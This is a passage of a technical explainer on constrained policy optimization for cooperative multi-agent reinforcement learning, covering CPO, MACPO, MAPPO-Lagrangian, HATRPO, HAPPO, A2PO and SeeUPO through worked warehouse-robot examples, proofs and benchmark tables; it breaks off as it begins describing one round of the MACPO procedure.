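# Constrained policy optimization for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and what their guarantees assume

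## Background: cost budgets, trust regions and the single-agent method of 2017

Constrained policy optimization for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training agents that share one reward while keeping each agent's expected cost under a fixed limit. An agent, which may be a robot or software, learns by trial and error, and the limits cover what its designers want it to avoid in the process, such as collisions or driving too fast. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced two such methods in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*: MACPO, named after the paper, and the simpler MAPPO-Lagrangian. They also proved that an idealized version of the procedure never lowers the team's reward from one training step to the next and keeps every agent within its limit. The proof builds on a 2017 result for a single agent, which is also the source of most of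 the terminology and many of the practical difficulties.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Picture a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. At every time step it is in some state $s$, a description of where the robot, the shelves and the people are. The robot takes an action $a$, such as entering a crossing or waiting, and the warehouse moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that fixes how likely each action is in each state. Each step also yields a reward $r_t$, here one point per parcel delivered, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected total reward

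$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$.

Costs are a second signal of the same form. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a person. Its expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ uses the same discounted sum, and the designer sets a cost budget $d$ that this total must not exceed. A policy with $J_C(\pi)\le d$ is feasible, and the difference $d-J_C(\pi)$ is its slack. This model is called a constrained Markov decision process. The budget limits only the average, so a robot with a budget of 25 may incur a cost of 60 one day if its costs on other days are low enough to keep the average at or below 25.

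Put a second robot in the warehouse and the model becomes a constrained Markov game. Gu and colleagues define it for $n$ agents that share one state and one reward function. Each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi^i(a^i|s)$. Given the state, the agents draw their actions independently, so the joint policy is a product policy:

$$\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a|s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i(a^i|s).$$

The reward $R(s,\mathbf a)$ depends on what all of them do. An agent may have several cost functions $C^i_j$, each with a budget $c^i_j$, and the joint policy is feasible if

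$$J^i_j(\boldsymbol\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i_j$$

for every agent $i$ and every one of its costs $j$. An agent's cost at any moment depends on the state and on that agent's own action, and on nothing else. The second robot therefore cannot add to the first one's bill at the same instant, but it can do so a moment later, for instance by leaving a pallet in the aisle. Gu and colleagues defend this as realistic with the case of a car that crosses on a red light: it may put nobody else at risk at once, while the jam that follows creates hazards for the others.

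### Judging a new policy by old data

Before switching to a new policy, a learner needs to estimate its reward and cost. Trying out every candidate would be slow, and when costs are real, it could incur the very costs that the constraints are meant to limit. The learner therefore relies on data gathered under the current policy. The basic quantity it estimates from this data is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the equivalent for cost, so a positive value means that the action incurs more cost than average.

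Suppose the robot enters a crossing with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. If it enters, its expected total reward from then on is 52; if it waits, 48. The average is 50, so entering has an advantage of +2 and waiting has an advantage of −2. The corresponding expected costs are 21 and 19, so the cost advantages are +1 and −1. The robot's expected total cost is 20 and its budget is 25, so its slack is 5. With later time discounted, it spends a tenth of its time at crossings. Its behavior elsewhere stays the same throughout the example.

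An exact formula connects advantages to totals. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from it:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy $\pi'$ spends in state $s$. We don't know this share until we run the new policy, so the surrogate uses the old policy's share $d^\pi$, which we can estimate from the data already collected.

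A candidate policy that enters with probability 0.7 has an average cost advantage of $0.7-0.3=0.4$ at a crossing. The robot currently spends a tenth of its time at crossings, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so the surrogate predicts 4 extra units of cost, for a total of 24. But a robot that enters more often spends less time waiting and reaches crossings more often. If the fraction of time it spends at crossings rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the true increase is 5.2 and the total is 25.2, slightly over budget. If a candidate enters with probability 0.9 and the fraction rises to 0.16, the surrogate predicts an increase of 6 but the true increase is 9.6, an error three times as large.

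| Probability of entering | Average KL divergence | Surrogate reward | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (current) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 58 | 24 | 25.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 66 | 28 | 32.8 |

The second column holds a measure of how far the candidate has moved. In a single state the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

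The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions agree. At the crossing, the move from 0.5 to 0.7 gives $0.7\ln 1.4+0.3\ln 0.6\approx 0.082$. The robot spends a tenth of its time there and nothing changes elsewhere, so the average is about 0.008. A trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one stays below a small number $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the 0.7 candidate is inside and the 0.9 candidate is outside. The surrogate is fairly reliable inside the region, but not reliable enough if the estimate is already close to the budget, as the 0.7 row shows.

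### Constrained Policy Optimization

The method that Achiam and colleagues derived from these pieces, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, rests on a limit to how wrong the surrogate can be. For costs they proved that

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)}.$$

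The first term on the right is the surrogate, and the second bounds its error. The error bound grows with the average KL divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ and with $\epsilon_C$, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. A matching lower bound holds for reward, with the error term subtracted.

The two bounds together give a safe update, which considers only policies whose upper bound on cost is within the budget and picks the one with the highest lower bound on reward. If the current policy is feasible, it is one of the candidates, and its lower bound on the gain in reward is exactly zero. The chosen policy's bound is therefore at least zero, so its true reward is no lower than before, and its true cost is within the budget. If the first policy is feasible, repeating the update keeps every later policy feasible and never lowers the reward. The proof for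 teams reuses this argument almost line by line.

The drawback is the size of the steps. The allowance has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, which at $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies everything by 10,000. In the warehouse example, maximizing the lower bound on reward would move the probability of entering from 0.5 to about 0.501. Achiam and colleagues saw the problem and replaced the allowances with a trust region. The update that they proposed for practical use is

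$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The update maximizes the surrogate reward while keeping the surrogate cost within the budget and the policy inside the trust region. With $\delta=0.01$, the trust region would now stop the robot at a probability of just under 0.72, where the surrogate cost is about 24.4.

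Larger steps come at the price of a weaker guarantee. Whenever the update problem has a solution, the same theorem yields

$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the reward counterpart of $\epsilon_C$. Reward may now fall and cost may now exceed the budget, each by a bounded amount. How much comfort is in the bound depends on the numbers. For the step to 0.7 in the example, $\epsilon_C$ is 0.4 and the permitted excess comes to about 560 units of cost, on a budget of 25. If no single step can cost more than 1, the total cannot pass 100 anyway, so here the bound excludes nothing. It does identify what the excess depends on, and it shrinks as $\delta$ does, but a user with a discount factor near 1 should not read it as a promise that the budget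 will hold.

CPO needs further approximations when the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters $\theta$. It treats reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, which turns the update into a small problem with a known solution. It then runs a line search, shortening the proposed step until the estimates from the sampled data satisfy the constraints. Because these are only estimates, a bad batch of data can still take the policy over budget.

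Sometimes the update problem still has a solution from there, and the next step repairs the damage without special treatment. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step,

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the surrogate cost and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. This is the move that lowers the (linearized) cost most within the trust region. Reward does not appear in the formula at all, so the agent may get worse at its job for as long as recovery lasts. As an extra precaution Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost itself, in the form of a learned prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon. They called this cost shaping.

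### Putting a price on cost

The older way to handle a budget is to put a price on cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is such a price: the learner maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. The usual rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$, so the price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it has slack. A fixed price would be simpler, but it is hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a fixed price of 1, it ran up enormous costs, and with a price of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. An adjustable price removes the guessing and brings in a delay. Suppose that the warehouse robot enters with probability 0.9, at a true cost of 32.8. With $\alpha=0.035$, the rate that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, used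 in their tests, the price goes up by 0.27 per update. Going by the advantages above, entering stops paying off only once the price passes 2, so the robot stays over budget for about eight updates. CPO has multipliers too, inside its small optimization problem, but it computes them afresh at each step and so carries no outdated price along. Whether the right price leads to the best feasible policy is a separate matter, and for teams it can fail to.

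Many Lagrangian methods pair the multiplier with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 as a cheaper substitute for a trust region. PPO works with the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability. For an action with advantage $A$ its objective is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint (this $\epsilon$ is a setting, often 0.2, and has nothing to do with the one in the bounds). With $\epsilon=0.2$ the warehouse robot gains from raising its probability of entering from 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat and the gradient vanishes. Clipping needs no second derivatives, which is why it is cheap. It is also a softer limit than a trust region, because nothing in it forbids a larger move, and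 some versions of PPO add a rule that ends the update if the KL divergence grows too large. PPO with a multiplier goes by the name of PPO-Lagrangian; MAPPO-Lagrangian is its counterpart for teams.

### How well CPO kept its budget

In the first experiments with CPO, Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. They also trained the point mass and the ant to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost to the limit and held it there, almost exactly in the simpler tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it during training. The ant, for example, stayed roughly within its budget until it learned to run, around iteration 350, when its cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at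 1,000, a very high value, kept the point mass safe but considerably reduced its reward. In most of these tests, the plotted cost included the safety margin from cost shaping. Without the margin, CPO slightly exceeded the true budget.

The ranking reversed two years later, when *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested the existing methods on the 18 constrained tasks of *Safety Gym*, a common set of test environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered arena whose layout changed every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact incurred a cost of 1, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives the averages over all tasks, on a scale where plain PPO, which ignores costs, scores 1. CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO),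 which has no cost budget.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no budget | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded its budget on nearly all the tasks, while the Lagrangian methods more or less stayed within it. Ray and colleagues, who included the first author of the CPO paper, wrote that this contradicted the 2017 result. They blamed CPO's approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. On the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the budget by slightly more than plain PPO did. The Lagrangian methods kept that robot close to its budget, but with almost no reward, so it stayed safe by doing hardly anything.

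These results call for some caution because Ray and colleagues left out the cost shaping of 2017, tuned every method by hand and ran each one only three times per task. On a newer benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found that with three runs the 95% confidence interval for final scores still extended about 40% of the average to either side. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold in the average excess over 18 tasks.

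Newer comparisons are less lopsided than the 2019 results. Belouadah and colleagues trained twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite, again with a budget of 25 and five runs each. CPO finished over budget on at least four of the nine tasks. Three of the overruns were small, with average costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 28.1, but the average reached 33.3 on a task where a car has to press buttons. On two tasks with a speed limit, CPO stayed well under budget, at 18.3 and 19.6. PPO-Lagrangian also finished over budget on four tasks, twice by less than one unit. Its delay showed up in the time it took to get back within budget after an overrun, which averaged between 5 and 26 rounds of data collection, depending on the task. Belouadah and colleagues were promoting their own method, which came out best on most tasks, but they had no obvious reason to favor CPO or PPO-Lagrangian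 over the other.

Final costs are also a poor measure of safety during training, which was CPO's selling point. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed near or above the limit for long stretches of training on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) tries to fix this by changing the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. It reported smaller violations than common methods. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, however, the modified method still finished above the cost limit on three of the nine tasks, all three involving navigation, so errors in estimating the cost evidently still cause violations.

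PPO-Lagrangian has the better record of ending training within budget, but its record on reward is mixed. Tomilin and colleagues, who did not test CPO, found that PPO-Lagrangian's final policy met the budget in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty. It earned the highest reward among the methods that met the budget in only two of those 23. Tuning may explain part of the reward results. On one task, narrowing the clipping interval from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which changed the ranking.

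### From one learner to several

Methods for teams usually rely on centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning program has access to the full state and every robot's actions and costs. It uses them to fit a critic, a network that estimates expected totals, from which the advantages are computed. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each robot applies its own policy to its own observations, without a constant link to the others. The formal model of Gu and colleagues instead assumes that every policy reads the full state at all times.

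Pooled data still come from the old policies. A single robot's surrogate is inaccurate because the new policy visits states in different proportions. With a teammate, there is a second source of error. In the definitions of Gu and colleagues, the states in an agent's surrogate come from the old joint policy, and the expected cost of its action is averaged over what its teammates used to do. Suppose that two warehouse robots each enter a crossing with probability 0.5, so that they meet there 25% of the time, block each other and deliver nothing. Each now considers raising its own probability to 0.7. Because its data show the other robot entering half the time, each expects meetings to rise to 35%. If both make the change, they will meet 49% of the time, even though each has stayed within its trust region and correctly estimated the effect of its own change. The problem is how agents can learn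 from data gathered under their teammates' old policies and still be sure that the team's reward will not fall and that every budget will hold.

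## 2021: Why teammates update one at a time

The problem at the warehouse crossing can be reduced to a game with two agents and a single move. Each agent plays 0 or 1, and the team's reward is

$$R(0,0)=0,\qquad R(1,0)=R(0,1)=1,\qquad R(1,1)=-1.$$

Playing 1 means entering. One robot can get through, but two collide. Both agents currently play 0, and each calculates that switching to 1 would raise the reward by 1, which is true if the other keeps playing 0. If both switch, the reward falls to −1. If they take turns, the first agent switches and the reward rises to 1. The second then keeps playing 0, because switching would lower the reward to −1.

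*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each agent also has a trust region. Two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with variance 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The agents learn only the means of their curves, which start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. A trust region with $\delta=0.5$ lets each mean move by up to 1. The first agent's teammate has a positive mean, so the first agent raises its own to 0.75 and expects a reward of 0.19. The second agent's teammate has a negative mean, so the second agent lowers its own to −0.75 and also expects 0.19. When both update at once, the expected reward is −0.56. If the second agent updates after the first, it raises its mean to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward is 0.94.

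If each mean had moved by less than 0.5, the expected reward would have risen even with simultaneous updates. The error from ignoring a teammate is proportional to the product of the two agents' changes, so it shrinks faster than the gains do as the steps get smaller. The benefit of updating one agent at a time is that the team can take larger steps.

### Splitting the team's advantage

To update in turn, each agent needs a way to measure its own contribution, given what earlier agents have already decided. Number the agents in the order of their turns. Let $Q^{1:m}(s,a^{1:m})$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the first $m$ agents take the given actions, the others draw theirs from their current policies, and everyone follows the current policies from then on. With $m=0$ this is just the average value $V(s)$. The advantage of agent $m$, given the earlier agents' actions, is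 the change that its own action makes:

$$A^{m}(s,a^{1:m-1},a^m)=Q^{1:m}(s,a^{1:m})-Q^{1:m-1}(s,a^{1:m-1}).$$

The multi-agent advantage decomposition states that these contributions add up to the advantage of the joint action:

$$A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A^{m}(s,a^{1:m-1},a^m).$$

The proof is a telescoping sum. Written out, the right-hand side is

$$(Q^{1}-V)+(Q^{1:2}-Q^{1})+\dots+(Q^{1:n}-Q^{1:n-1}),$$

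where every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $Q^{1:n}-V$ survives, which is the joint advantage by definition.

In the two-action game, $V=0$ because both agents currently play 0. The first agent's switch has an advantage of $1-0=1$. Once the first agent has switched, the second agent's switch has an advantage of $-1-1=-2$. The sum is $1+(-2)=-1$, which is what the team gets when both switch. Updating both agents at the same time in effect adds $1+1$ and gives a predicted gain of 2.

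The identity holds for any shared reward and any order of agents. Kuba and colleagues did not need the assumption, required by some earlier methods for teams such as QMIX, that the team's value function can be assembled from separate functions for each agent.

### The sequential update and its proof

Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on the decomposition: HATRPO (Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation) and HAPPO, its cheaper relative based on PPO. "Heterogeneous" means that each agent has its own policy parameters. Both are approximations of an idealized procedure. In each round the procedure draws a random order, and then agent $m$ solves

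$$\pi^{m}_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi^m}\Big[L^{m}\big(\boldsymbol\pi^{1:m-1}_{k+1},\pi^m\big)-C\,D^{\max}_{KL}\big(\pi^m_k,\pi^m\big)\Big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\,\max_{s,\mathbf a}|A(s,\mathbf a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The surrogate $L^m$ is the agent's expected advantage, with states drawn from the old data but earlier agents' actions drawn from their *new* policies:

$$L^{m}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\boldsymbol\pi_k},\;a^{1:m-1}\sim\boldsymbol\pi^{1:m-1}_{k+1},\;a^m\sim\pi^m}\big[A^m(s,a^{1:m-1},a^m)\big].$$

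The penalty uses the largest KL divergence over all states, where CPO uses the average, and it puts the old policy first.

The proof that the shared reward never falls starts with a 2015 result by Schulman and colleagues for a single agent. Applied to the whole team as if it were one agent, it gives

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\boldsymbol\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\boldsymbol\pi_k},\,\mathbf a\sim\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}}\big[A(s,\mathbf a)\big]-C\,D^{\max}_{KL}(\boldsymbol\pi_k,\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}).$$

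By the decomposition, the middle term equals $\sum_m L^m$. The penalty splits up as well, because the team follows a product policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so in any one state the joint KL divergence is the sum of the agents' own divergences, and the largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values. Hence

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\boldsymbol\pi_k)+\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L^m-C\,D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi^m_k,\pi^m_{k+1})\Big].$$

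Each bracket is the quantity that agent $m$ maximized in its turn. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes its bracket zero because the KL divergence and the old policy's average advantage are both zero, whatever the earlier agents have done. The maximum of each bracket is therefore at least zero, and so is their sum, which gives $J(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\boldsymbol\pi_k)$.

The last step of the argument would fail if the agents updated simultaneously. Agent $m$'s bracketed term contains the new policies of agents 1 to $m-1$, so the agent can only maximize it once those policies are fixed. If all agents update at once, they maximize quantities other than their bracketed terms, and these quantities do not add up to the team's gain.

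As with CPO, the guarantee requires tiny steps because the penalty factor $C$ is large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, it is 39,600. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on each agent's average KL divergence and finds the step with the same approximations and line search as CPO. HAPPO uses clipping instead, and the proof does not exactly cover either algorithm.

Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO with MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which updates all agents at once using a common critic. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the limbs of a simulated robot are separate agents, both earned more reward than MAPPO, and their lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost every task, perhaps because enforcing a trust region follows the theory more closely than clipping does. All three methods won every time in three battles from the video game StarCraft II, so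 those results did not show which was better.

Kuba and colleagues also proved that if every order of agents keeps a fixed chance of coming up, any joint policy the idealized procedure approaches in the long run is a Nash equilibrium, from which no agent can raise the reward by changing its policy alone. Such an equilibrium may fall short of the best joint policy. Suppose a team earns 1 when both agents play 0, 2 when both play 1 and nothing when they differ. Both playing 0 is then an equilibrium, and updating one agent at a time can get stuck there. When they fixed the order of agents on two of the robot tasks, HATRPO's final reward was lower, especially with six agents.

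Sharing one set of parameters among all agents also hurt. The proof requires separate parameters, because otherwise one agent's update would change every agent's policy. Sharing can also make the best joint policy impossible to represent. Suppose $n$ agents earn a reward of 1 only if the first half play 0 and the second half play 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can do this easily. If they all follow the same policy and act independently, their best option is to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which succeeds with probability $2/2^n$, or about 0.002 for ten agents.

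### How later agents account for earlier changes

Agent $m$ has to average over its predecessors' new behavior, but the data show only their old behavior. HATRPO and HAPPO bridge the gap by reweighting. They take each recorded joint action and multiply its estimated advantage by the ratio of its new to its old probability, for every agent that has already updated. The weighted advantage $M$ starts as the joint advantage estimate, $M^1=\hat A(s,\mathbf a)$, and after each turn becomes

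$$M^{m+1}(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{\pi^m_{k+1}(a^m|s)}{\pi^m_k(a^m|s)}\,M^m(s,\mathbf a).$$

Agent $m$ then improves its policy as a single learner would, using $M^m$ in place of the ordinary advantage, and the whole team needs only one critic.

The ratios are defined only if the old policies gave every action a nonzero probability, which the theory assumes. So suppose both agents in the two-action game play 1 with probability 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.28. The first agent then raises its probability to 0.6. Its ratio is $0.6/0.2=3$ where it played 1 and $0.4/0.8=0.5$ where it played 0.

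| First and second agent's actions | Share of old data | Joint advantage | Weight for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.04 | −1.28 | 3 |

Without the weights, the second agent's action 1 has an average advantage of 0.32 and its action 0 has −0.08, so it would also play 1 more often. If it too raised its probability of playing 1 to 0.6, the team's expected reward would drop to 0.12. With the weights, the averages are −0.48 for action 1 and 0.32 for action 0, so the second agent plays 1 less often. If it lowers that probability to 0.1, the expected reward rises to 0.52.

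The table also shows the weakness of this correction. Collisions make up 4% of the data and count threefold, so a few chance observations can sway the estimate. The problem grows with more agents because the ratios multiply. Ten predecessors with a ratio of 1.2 each produce a weight of about 6.2.

### Does each turn help?

The guarantee for HATRPO and HAPPO covers the whole round of updates, so the reward might not rise after each agent's turn. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason. The ratios correct for the earlier agents' new policies at the current step, but the advantages still assume that every agent follows its old policy from the next step on, even though the earlier agents have already changed theirs. The paper bounds the resulting error for a single turn of HAPPO, and one term in the bound depends only on how far the earlier agents' policies have moved.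 An agent cannot reduce that term by taking a smaller step, so its update may undo part of the earlier agents' gains.

The simplest fix is to collect new data after every agent's update, but a team of $n$ agents would then need $n$ batches per round. Wang and colleagues instead proposed Agent-by-agent Policy Optimization (A2PO), which recomputes the advantages from the same batch before each agent's update. In each recorded run, it gives less weight to later steps that the partly updated team would be less likely to take. If this estimate is accurate, a small enough step that raises an agent's surrogate also raises the team's reward. The remaining estimation error, $\xi_i$ for agent $i$, does not shrink when the agent takes a smaller step. Wang and colleagues argue that it falls as the critic learns, so each agent's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

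They also compared how far each method's surrogate can be from the true reward of the new joint policy. In the table, $\alpha_i$ is the largest shift in agent $i$'s action probabilities in any state (the total variation distance), $S_i=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_i$ is the total shift of the first $i$ agents to update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. CoPPO (Wu et al., 2021) updates all agents at once but multiplies their ratios together in its objective. The last column is calculated for five agents with $\alpha_i=0.001$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$.

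| Method | Updates | Bound on the error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | simultaneous | $\frac{4\epsilon S_n}{1-\gamma}$ | 2.0 |
| CoPPO | simultaneous | $\frac{4\epsilon\gamma S_n^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma S_n)}$ | 0.66 |
| HAPPO | sequential | same as CoPPO | 0.66 |
| A2PO | sequential | $\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i S_i}{1-\gamma+\gamma S_i}+\frac{\sum_i\xi_i}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.44 + 100 × total estimation error |

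In this example no surrogate can predict a gain of more than 1.0. MAPPO's bound is 2.0, and it stays at twice the largest predictable gain however small the steps are, so it can never certify an improvement. This makes MAPPO look worse than it is, because the derivation leaves out how the interaction between teammates shrinks with the product of their changes. Later work found guarantees even for independent PPO learners. CoPPO's bound equals HAPPO's, which suggests that accounting for teammates' changes matters more for the bound than updating one at a time. A2PO's bound is the tightest only if the estimation errors of all five agents add up to less than about 0.002, on a scale where the largest advantage is 1, and few critics are that accurate.

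A2PO did better in tests than this condition would suggest. Across nine StarCraft II battles, its median win rates averaged 96.9%, against 90.5% for CoPPO, 88.7% for MAPPO and 81.9% for HAPPO. HAPPO's last place is weak evidence about turn-taking, because all the agents shared parameters in these battles and HAPPO's theory requires separate ones. In simulated five-a-side football, where the agents had separate policies, A2PO scored 9.0 goals on average, CoPPO 4.4, HAPPO 2.7 and MAPPO 2.0. Adding the recomputed advantages to HAPPO improved it considerably, though A2PO stayed ahead. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to clipping, because A2PO also limits the product of the earlier agents' ratios.

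### Which order?

Kuba and colleagues drew the order at random. A2PO alternates between picking an agent at random and picking the one with the largest expected absolute advantage, which worked better in its tests than a purely random, purely greedy or fixed order. For language-model agents, a fixed order worked best in *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to complete tasks over several turns of interaction with software and treated each turn as a separate member of a team. All turns share one reward, which depends on the outcome of the whole task. *SeeUPO* compared three update orders by training Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, and on BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions. The scores are average success rates in percent over four attempts per task.

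| Update order | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn first | 63.60 | 58.00 |
| First turn first | 56.14 | 54.25 |
| Random | 33.33 | 51.25 |
| Before training | 20.18 | 40.25 |

Hu and colleagues explain the result by backward induction. Unlike the simultaneous actions of a robot team, the turns of a conversation happen in sequence, and the value of an early turn depends on how well later turns build on it. When the last turn is updated first, each earlier turn is then optimized against later turns that have already improved. In a random order, an early turn may be optimized against later behavior that is about to change. For an idealized version with exact advantages, they prove that updating from last to first converges to the best joint policy, which is a stronger guarantee than convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

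The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Updating the first turn first also makes every turn adapt to outdated later behavior, yet it scored far above random order on AppWorld. By another measure, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, random order did slightly better than first-to-last on BFCL v4 (61% against 59%). All turns also share one network, so an update for turn 5 changes the policy for turn 4. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires separate policies, but argue that a large model can behave differently enough from turn to turn. Updating turn by turn took about one and a half times as long per training step as the common methods they compared it with.

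### What taking turns requires

All agents must use the same batch of data and follow a common schedule, in which each agent waits for its predecessors to finish, updates its policy, and then holds it fixed for the rest of the round. An agent that updates out of turn changes a quantity that others have already relied on. Waiting also lengthens training, so Wang and colleagues updated agents in blocks when teams were large.

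An agent also needs information about its predecessors' new policies, but not necessarily their parameters. It is enough for each agent to pass the next one the running weight $M$, which is one number for each recorded joint action. Computing $M$ requires a joint advantage estimate, and therefore a critic trained on data from all agents.

Finally, the agents must share one reward, because the proof adds up their gains and those gains must be in the same quantity. Suppose the second agent in the two-action game had a private bonus of 3 for playing 1. After the first agent switched, the second would switch too, gaining 1 with the bonus included while the team's reward fell from 1 to −1. Each agent in a constrained Markov game likewise has its own costs, so Gu and colleagues had to bound them by a separate argument.

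## October 2021: The safety theorem for teams and the assumption behind each step

The team shares a reward, but each agent has its own cost budget. If robot 1 lowers its cost by two units, robot 2 is no closer to meeting its budget, so a proof about budgets has to track each agent's cost separately while all the others change their policies too. Gu and colleagues limited how much each agent's policy may change in one round, based on the slack left in its teammates' budgets. According to their main result, Theorem 4.4, every joint policy in the resulting sequence keeps all costs within budget and earns at least as much reward as the one before it.

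The reward half of the theorem is sound for any round that begins within budget. The cost half needs a condition that the 2021 paper does not state, and an example with two robots shows what goes wrong without it. (Gu and colleagues followed up with a journal version in 2023. The formulas and theorem numbers here are those of 2021.)

### One round of the procedure

Suppose that each agent has a single cost, so that $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected cost and $c^i$ is its budget. One round of Algorithm 1, as the paper numbers it, has five steps:

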